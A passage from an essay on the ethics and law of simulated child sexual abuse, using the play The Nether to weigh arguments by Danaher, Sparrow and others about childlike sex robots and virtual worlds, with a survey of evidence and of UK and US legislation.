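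Sims might argue that a society which lets people kill in games has no grounds to object to what his guests do in the Hideaway. But the killings people accept in games are mostly quick, impersonal and a means to something else. Woodnut has played jacks with Iris and grown fond of her, and he kills her because Papa demands it. If Sims's comparison fails for the killing, it doesn't help defend the abuse either.

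### Danaher's case for a criminal law

Danaher's 2014 paper takes up the further question of whether the law may step in. He considers sex robots that cannot suffer, used in a way that has no effect on how anyone treats other people. His argument has two premises:

1. The criminal law may regulate conduct that is morally wrong even if it has no harmful effects on others.
2. Using robots to replicate rape or child sexual abuse is wrong in this way.

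The first premise is a form of legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality can be a reason to make it a crime. Danaher adopts a modest version, in which an act must be wrong for the law to forbid it, but being wrong is not enough. He takes two rules from other philosophers for deciding which wrongs qualify.

Steven Wall argues that if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also protect their moral character, because living well requires self-respect, which depends on character. Antony Duff would let the law deal with public wrongs, meaning those that call for a collective response and deserve public condemnation. His examples include hate speech and extreme pornography. Danaher argues only that someone who accepts either theory should accept his first premise. He defends neither theory and admits to a good deal of sympathy for the liberal view that rejects that premise.

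A liberal will object that adults should be responsible for their own characters. Wall replies that the law can make an option harder without removing it, and that choosing not to legislate also shapes how people live. Both points are true, but they apply equally to a law against gloating. Duff's test is narrower, and Danaher uses Patridge to argue that robotic abuse meets it, because a person who ignores what the act means fails the rest of society.

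Danilo Scoccia, whom Danaher cites, raises the most awkward case for liberals, which is the desecration of corpses. Most liberals want to keep the laws against it, even though a corpse cannot suffer. They can point to grieving relatives or to the wishes of the person who died, but neither reply covers a body that nobody knew or misses. I think the first premise survives in a weak form. There are probably a few harmless acts that the law may forbid, but it is hard to say which.

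Danaher begins his defence of the second premise with an English case. The court convicted a man of an attempted drugs offence, although the powder he was carrying turned out to be harmless vegetable matter. Someone who abused a robot, mistaking it for a real child, would be guilty in the same way. Danaher applies Patridge's two possibilities to the ordinary user, who knows it is a robot. Such a user either desires real abuse or is insensitive to its meaning.

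Danaher thinks this holds more strongly for robots than for games. The philosopher Gert Gooskens argues that a player who acts through an image only intends the deed "as if". Danaher answers that a person using a robot touches it directly, as himself. He also cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table, even though they knew it was fake. He concludes that anyone who enjoys robotic abuse either lacks this resistance or has suppressed it.

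The experiment shows that people dislike such acts, but dislike alone is not a reason to think them wrong. Danaher's argument also has a gap, because it mostly shows that the acts reveal a bad character, whereas Wall's theory requires that they damage it. If a man had the desires before he had the robot, a ban might leave his character unchanged. Duff's theory avoids this problem, so Danaher's argument is stronger when it relies on Duff.

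The Hideaway falls between Danaher's categories. He treats fully immersive virtual reality as similar to the robot case, but he has in mind people who act without an avatar, whereas Sims's guests feel everything while using avatars that look like someone else. Danaher's conclusion is tentative. He thinks prison would probably be disproportionate, prefers fines, therapy or education, and would drop the proposal if good evidence showed that the robots reduced real abuse.

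### What the robots represent

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, leaves the law aside and asks whether it is wrong to build or use robots that look like adult women and can refuse sex. He argues that nobody can really rape a robot, so a robot designed to refuse can only refer to the rape of a woman. A user might object that he desires the robot as a robot. Sparrow replies that what an act represents, like what a word means, depends on how the community would understand it, and one user cannot change that alone.

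He finds two faults in the act apart from any effect on behaviour. It expresses disrespect for women, and taking pleasure in it, especially over a long period, shows a vicious character. The second point comes from virtue ethics, which judges people by their settled dispositions, including what they enjoy and desire as well as what they do.

Sparrow does not discuss childlike sex robots, but his argument extends to them easily. He finds robots that neither agree nor refuse a difficult case, because it is unclear whether sex with them represents rape. A robot that represents a child does not raise this difficulty, since a child cannot consent, whatever the robot says. He also judges designers more harshly than users, because designing such a machine takes sustained thought, money and a team. By that reasoning, Sims, who wrote the code for the Hideaway and runs it for profit, would be more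 blameworthy than his guests.

Sparrow sees a difficulty in his own view. Patting a robot dog does not make anyone kind, so it is odd that mistreating a robot should show someone to be cruel. Mulert's claim about respect has much the same problem. Sparrow suggests that it may take more to be virtuous than to be vicious. This seems right to me for cruelty, because enjoying the thought of someone's pain is already part of being cruel, whereas kindness involves doing somebody some good.

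### Novels, actors and the play itself

If it is wrong to represent child abuse, Haley and her actors have done wrong too. Sparrow takes this worry seriously, writing that art and literature would be fraught if we had to answer for every thought they prompted as though we believed it. But he points out that people still condemn racist representations.

Danaher suggests in a footnote that players bear more responsibility than readers, because a player creates the representation each time, while a novel's author has already created it for the reader. The same reasoning would also apply to actors, who create theirs at every performance. Haley thinks people inhabit avatars much as actors inhabit characters, and Doyle, a grown man whom Sims employs to play a girl, is close to being an actor.

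The better reply is that actors and guests do it for different reasons. Patridge allows that a black artist may use racist imagery to draw attention to racism. An actor playing Papa can represent a man's desire without sharing it, and the scene stops before any abuse. Cecchinato's definition of fantasy leads to the same conclusion, since someone who roots for Tony Soprano is imagining Tony's life and not their own. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2019), in *Players, Characters, and the Gamer’s Dilemma*, also think we should approach the dilemma through how players relate to what their characters do, rather than through permissibility and harm.

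Spectators may also be open to moral criticism. Boer and Montefiore regard the player as a perpetrator and the film viewer as a witness, but they argue that a film can make witnessing uncomfortable enough to raise moral questions of its own. Their example is a long, unbroken scene of sexual violence in Gaspar Noé's *Irréversible* (2002), which may lead viewers to reflect on what they are watching or to walk out. Someone could also go to see *The Nether*, or read a novel, for the pleasure that Sims's guests pay for. The arguments from character would then count against that person rather than the work.

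This distinction is easier to make in a moral judgement than in a law. In a review for Spiked, David Bowden noted the irony of staging a play about the limits of fantasy in London, where the Lord Chamberlain censored plays until the 1960s. A law could ban childlike sex robots without affecting the theatre, because it can be limited to a kind of object. But in the Hideaway adults play parts for one another, as actors do, so a law against what they portray would need a careful exception for Haley's cast.

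## Whether a substitute protects children: the play and childlike sex robots

Of the defences Sims gives Morris, only the outlet argument could make her want the Hideaway to stay open. If the consent and imagination arguments succeed, she should leave him alone. If the outlet argument succeeds, she will put children in danger by closing the realm. It has two premises:

1. Men like Sims have a lasting sexual desire for children that no treatment will cure.
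2. If they can act on this desire in the Hideaway, they will leave real children alone.

Sims concludes that real children are safer while the Hideaway is open.

The first premise has good support. Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, reports a general consensus among researchers that people do not choose paedophilia, a sexual interest in children who have not reached puberty, and that it cannot yet be cured. But people can often control a desire they cannot get rid of, and clinicians try to help them do so. Sims talks as if the only alternative to the Hideaway were abusing real children.

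The play offers little support for the second premise besides Sims's word. Morris has no case of a guest who went on to hurt a child, which counts slightly in Sims's favour, but such a case would be hard to find because the realm keeps every guest's identity secret.

The best evidence against him is Morris's repeated killing of Iris, since as far as the audience knows, she had no desires of this kind when she arrived. If the Hideaway can lead a detective to do this, it may strengthen the desires of guests who already had them. Still, nothing suggests that Morris has become a danger to real children, so her case shows only that the Hideaway can change people.

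The outlet argument also has to hold for the guests as a group. A man who would never have touched a child protects no child by visiting the Hideaway, and the visits might make him more dangerous. Sims checks that his guests are adults and takes their money, but nothing in the play suggests that he asks whether they would otherwise offend. If Sims was telling the truth about needing the outlet himself, Morris makes him more dangerous by closing the realm, though Haley doesn't show what he does next.

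### Arkin's comparison with methadone

In July 2014, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested that childlike sex robots could treat paedophiles the way methadone treats heroin addicts. According to *How should we regulate child sex robots* (Danaher, 2020), he made the remark at a conference in Berkeley. A report on sex robots by the Foundation for Responsible Robotics (2017) cites a later New Scientist article in which Arkin said that some people should perhaps get such robots on prescription. He thought that virtual reality might serve as an outlet too, a view very close to Sims's.

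Methadone is an opioid that holds off withdrawal and craving without the rush of heroin. A clinic controls the dose, and trials have found that patients on it use less heroin. The comparison with robots is weak on each of these points. Someone who abstains from abusing children does not go through withdrawal like a heroin user. Methadone also works partly because it is unlike heroin, whereas a childlike robot is supposed to resemble a real child as closely as possible. And when methadone treatment fails, the patient bears most of the harm, but if treatment with a robot fails, a child bears most of it.

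Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on the ethics of robots, told the Foundation that fighting fire with fire works only in very specific contexts. He asked readers to imagine treating a racist by letting him abuse a robot with brown skin. If expressing racist feelings cured them, he wrote, little racism would be left. This is a good reply to the claim that outlets work in general, but sexual desire may behave differently from racism. Charles Ess, another scholar the Foundation consulted, criticised the proposal's assumption that sexual desire is an appetite like hunger, which people can satisfy with no further consequences.

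Arkin's proposal for robots is easier to defend than Sims's Hideaway in two respects. Guests in the Hideaway meet a consenting adult, whereas robot users would meet a machine, which could not die as Doyle does. A doctor would also decide who got a robot and could take it away again, while Sims himself decides who enters the Hideaway and earns more if his guests keep coming back.

On the other hand, people in the Hideaway might notice that a guest was becoming dangerous, while nobody would be there to notice this in someone using a robot at home. This is only a small point in Sims's favour, since his rules forbid anyone to ask about a guest's life outside.

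### The play's place in the debate

Arkin made his remark in the month Herrin's production of *The Nether* opened in London, more than a year after the Los Angeles premiere. There is no documented link between the remark and the play. The outlet argument is old, and Haley and Arkin could easily have come to it separately.

A 2015 Guardian column on virtual reality paedophilia brought the play into the public debate, but some of the main works on the robots do not use it. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics draws on *Westworld*, *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner* and does not list Haley in its bibliography. Danaher's 2019 paper sets out the outlet argument at length, citing Arkin as its source, but does not mention the play. Philosophers and theatre scholars who write about the play, such as Pham and Brant, mostly use it to think about virtual worlds.

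The closest real counterpart to Sims is a man who makes and sells childlike dolls and says he is a paedophile. According to the Foundation, he told the Atlantic in 2016 that nobody can change such desires and that he helps people express them legally and ethically. Like Sims, he makes money from the product he defends, and his own case is part of his evidence.

### Arguments for and against the robots

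The best-known advocate of sex robots in general is David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* predicts that people will form loving relationships with machines. His case is mainly about robots that represent adults. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who campaigns against sex robots, compares them to prostitution, in which the buyer's wishes count and the other person is treated as a thing. Her objection would apply more strongly to childlike robots, but it concerns what people learn about sex from the robots, and evidence would be needed to show that they make abuse more likely. The Foundation quotes the feminist writer Meghan Murphy, who tries to supply some evidence. She points out that prostitution and a huge pornography industry have not stopped rape, which is true, but an outlet could reduce a crime without stopping it.

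Marc Behrendt takes a middle position in *Reflections on moral challenges posed by a therapeutic childlike sexbot* (2018). He argues that childlike sex robots are inevitable because the technology is developing and people want them. He would therefore allow them under strict medical supervision, with guidelines from an ethics committee. He bases this on a loose reading of the harm principle. Supervision would keep the robots away from people who are merely curious, whereas Sims fails to keep such people out of his virtual world in the play. But supervision would not show that the robots work, and doctors do not usually prescribe a treatment just because people will want to buy it.

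Litska Strikwerda, a Dutch philosopher, argues against the robots in *Legal and Moral Implications of Child Sex Robots* (2017). As Danaher explains it, her argument follows Alasdair MacIntyre in connecting virtue with the goods that belong to an activity. She holds that the ideal form of sex is mutual, embodied and consensual, and that other forms lack at least one of these features. Masturbation, for example, is tolerable because it does not endorse ignoring anyone's consent. But a child cannot consent, so Strikwerda regards a sexual act with a childlike robot as a replica of one imposed on a child. She concludes that such acts are likely to "erode respect for persons".

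The word "erode" makes part of her conclusion a prediction, the opposite of Arkin's. If he turned out to be right about the effects, she could still say that the acts endorse something terrible, but no longer that they make people worse. Her argument also fits the Hideaway less well than it fits robots, because Doyle has agreed to take part, though the act the guests play out is still an imposed one.

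The philosophers Moen and Sterri, whom Danaher discusses, think the outlet argument changes how we should judge the user. In their view, a man who never chose his desires shows care and concern when he uses an unfeeling object to avoid hurting a child. This would be Sims's best answer to the charge of bad character.

Danaher gives three replies. First, the argument covers few people, since paedophiles are perhaps five per cent of the population and only some of those who abuse children. Second, whether choosing the substitute shows good character depends largely on whether it protects anyone, which is disputed. Third, a less bad act need not be a good one. Beating a man up is better than killing him but still reflects badly on the attacker. The third reply is right about the act but a little unfair to the person who chooses the substitute. Someone who hits a dummy to resist a strong urge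 to kill deserves some credit for trying, even if it doesn't help him.

### Danaher's case against running the test

Danaher accepts that proof of Arkin's hypothesis would be a good reason to relax the rules. Even then, he would not allow a general market, and would probably restrict use of the robots to licensed facilities and selected therapists. But in 2019 nobody had such proof. He cites a 2018 review by Cox-George and Bewley that found no evidence either way about the effects of sex robots. So he asks whether governments should permit experiments to find out.

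He thinks they should do so only if the experiment has a reasonable prospect of success, because it would use money and time that could go to other causes. The treatment has to have a plausible way of working, and researchers have to be able to tell whether it has worked. He compares a proposal that fails on both counts to a request for money from an inventor who has designed a perpetual motion machine but will not let anyone inspect the design or watch the trial. He does not think Arkin's hypothesis is as bad as that, but he has four doubts about it.

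The first objection is that providing a substitute goes against current treatment. The German Dunkelfeld project, which has offered preventive therapy since 2005, uses cognitive behavioural therapy and drugs to help people manage their desires without acting on them. Its organisers report good results, although they did not randomly assign patients to treatment. Clinicians' not providing outlets is only weak evidence that outlets fail, since hardly anyone has tried them. The project is stronger evidence against Sims's argument, because it offers the kind of alternative he leaves out.

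Danaher's second doubt concerns catharsis, the theory that people get rid of an unwanted emotion by venting it. Most experiments on anger have found the reverse. In one, people who hit a punching bag while picturing someone were then more likely to punish that person when they had the chance. According to the Foundation, Peter Fagan, who researches unusual sexual desires at Johns Hopkins, expected childlike dolls to have a similar effect, reinforcing the desire and often making people act on it with greater urgency.

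Anger may be a poor guide to sexual desire, which usually does subside for a while once satisfied, but the question is what happens over months and years. Moen and Sterri therefore look at pornography. They cite a survey in which paedophiles said that such material reduced their urges, and statistics from several countries in which abuse did not rise as child pornography became easier to get. Danaher answers that many kinds of crime fell over the same period and that much abuse goes unreported. He also cites research in which about 30 per cent of people convicted of possessing child pornography had also abused children. That figure is alarming, but it comes from people who were caught, and it cannot show whether the pornography led to the abuse. It is also unclear how far any of this evidence applies to dolls, since much of the material shows real children.

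The third doubt is about science as an institution. Many findings in psychology and medicine have not held up when other researchers repeated the studies, and journals prefer positive results. After more than forty years of research on pornography, experts still disagree about its effects, and Danaher expects the same disagreement about robots. He acknowledges that this could be an argument against testing anything, but replies that other hypotheses have more to recommend them or carry less risk.

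His last doubt seems the most serious. The name "Dunkelfeld", or "dark field", refers to the fact that most paedophiles and most abuse stay hidden. Researchers would have to rely on volunteers and on people the police had already caught, and a randomised trial would be very hard to run. Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who spoke at the same event as Arkin, said that money for such work was scarce and that few paedophiles would be willing to take part.

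Danaher concludes that governments should restrict the robots, though not necessarily with prison sentences. This position is firmer than his tentative one of 2014, but he calls the opposite view reasonable and lists conditions for anyone who wants to go ahead. Researchers should register every study in advance, publish all results and take no money from the industry. They should also track each robot and plan how to withdraw them all if they prove harmful.

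Despite Danaher's argument, a ban will leave some children unprotected if Arkin is right, and without a test nobody will ever know. Danaher can reply that we would not find out from a bad test either. The case for restriction then depends heavily on his claim that using the robots is wrong in itself. Someone who rejects that claim has much less reason to treat a ban as the cautious choice.

### What is known about people who own dolls

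Childlike dolls already exist, so researchers can study their owners without building a robot. The first figures came from customs officers. *Child sex dolls and robots*, Chatterjee's study of the British law, cites 2017 reports that officials had intercepted 123 dolls in just over a year. Prosecutors charged seven people with importing them, six of whom also faced allegations connected with child pornography. The Crown Prosecution Service has said that the dolls "can be an indicator of other offending".

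We can infer little about owners in general from the six cases out of seven, because prosecutors may have been more likely to bring charges where the police had found something else, and the figures leave out everyone who ordered a doll and was not charged. A reviewer of Danaher's paper gave the example of a town where every burglar has a tattoo but only five per cent of tattooed people are burglars, so a ban on tattoos would be absurd. Danaher replies that dolls and abuse, unlike tattoos and burglary, have an obvious connection, which is a sexual interest in children. That connection is a reason for the police to take an interest in someone who buys a doll, but it is not evidence that the doll made him more dangerous.

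In a study published in 2022, the psychologists Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley surveyed people attracted to children and compared those who owned childlike sex dolls with those who did not. Owners reported less preoccupation with sex and less arousal at imagined scenes of abuse, but they expected to enjoy sexual contact with children more than non-owners did. The first two findings could support Sims's argument that a substitute protects children, while the third could support Morris's case against him.

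Neither finding shows how dolls affect people. The survey compared two groups at one time, so the owners may have differed from the other group before they bought dolls. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusual, and they have reasons to present themselves well, especially if they want dolls to stay legal. Most importantly, what people say about their desires doesn't establish whether they have abused children. To measure the effect on offending, researchers would have to follow many similar people, with and without dolls, for years, and they would still miss unreported abuse.

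### The law in the United Kingdom

British prosecutors have long had to rely on section 42 of the Customs Consolidation Act 1876, which bans the import of indecent or obscene articles. From 2017, the Crown Prosecution Service used it against people who ordered childlike dolls from abroad. In one case that Chatterjee describes, the court sentenced a man to two years in prison for importing a doll, which showed no real victim, but only eight months for making and possessing indecent images of real children. Chatterjee notes how seriously the court took the doll.

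The customs law does not cover a doll that someone makes or already owns in Britain. The solicitors VHS Fletchers quote official guidance that possession is not unlawful in itself in England and Wales, so prosecutors should not assume that a suspect knew importing was a crime. Other laws are hard to apply because they deal with images, and a doll is hard to describe as one. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and images that look like photographs, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 extends to drawings and other images of imaginary children.

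The law might apply more readily to the Hideaway than to a doll. Chatterjee thinks the wording of the 1978 Act may cover virtual reality, and the 2009 Act applies to moving images produced by any means. The 2009 Act's test is whether an image gives the impression of a child, so the fact that Iris is really a man of 65 would not help Sims.

Chatterjee proposed new offences for dolls, with the strictest rules for any modelled on a real child. She would exempt an imaginary figure made at home for private use, because a ban would interfere too much with privacy and free expression. Parliament is considering a broader law, the *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026), sponsored by the Liberal Democrat MP Munira Wilson. The government announced its support on 4 September 2026 in *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls*. Making, selling or owning a doll would carry up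 to five years in prison. The bill went through committee on 21 October and was still in the House of Commons at the beginning of November, according to UK Parliament.

The government says the law will help prevent abusers from harming real children. In the same announcement, the children's charity NSPCC says more cautiously that using the dolls could desensitise people, and that there is no comprehensive evidence that they prevent abuse. The group CEASE welcomed the bill and asked the government to show the same urgency about digital equivalents.

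Parliament has already acted on some of these. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse images. Many of these images look like real children, so they have victims, which the Hideaway and an imaginary doll do not. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and was due to take effect on 29 June, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

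### The law in the United States

Sims has more support in American law. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal law against "virtual" child pornography made without real children. The government had argued that such material sustained the market for abuse and encouraged abusers. As the Foundation reports, the court replied that a "mere tendency" to encourage crime was not enough to justify a ban on speech. By that standard, Morris would need more than a suspicion that the Hideaway's guests might go on to commit crimes. But the ruling did not protect obscene material, and in 2003 Congress passed a law against obscene images of minors that applies even if the child does not exist and can cover computer-generated images.

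No federal law deals specifically with childlike dolls. Representative Dan Donovan of New York sponsored a bill to ban importing and transporting them, the CREEPER Act (Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots). It rested on the claim that the dolls lead to rape and make it easier, which is far more than the research could support. The House passed the bill in June 2018, but it stalled in the Senate.

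The current version, *Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots Act 2.0* (2025), was introduced in the House on 11 February 2025 and went to the Judiciary Committee the same day, but had gone no further by June 2026. According to Congress Docket's *CREEPER Act 2.0*, it would also make it a crime to buy, sell or possess a doll. PolicySoup's *CREEPER Act 2.0* explains that the bill's definition includes robots and that a first trafficking offence could bring up to five years in prison.

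Florida banned the dolls in 2019, and its law became a model for the new federal bill. Congressman Buchanan's office counted five states with bans, including Tennessee and Kentucky, in an undated release.
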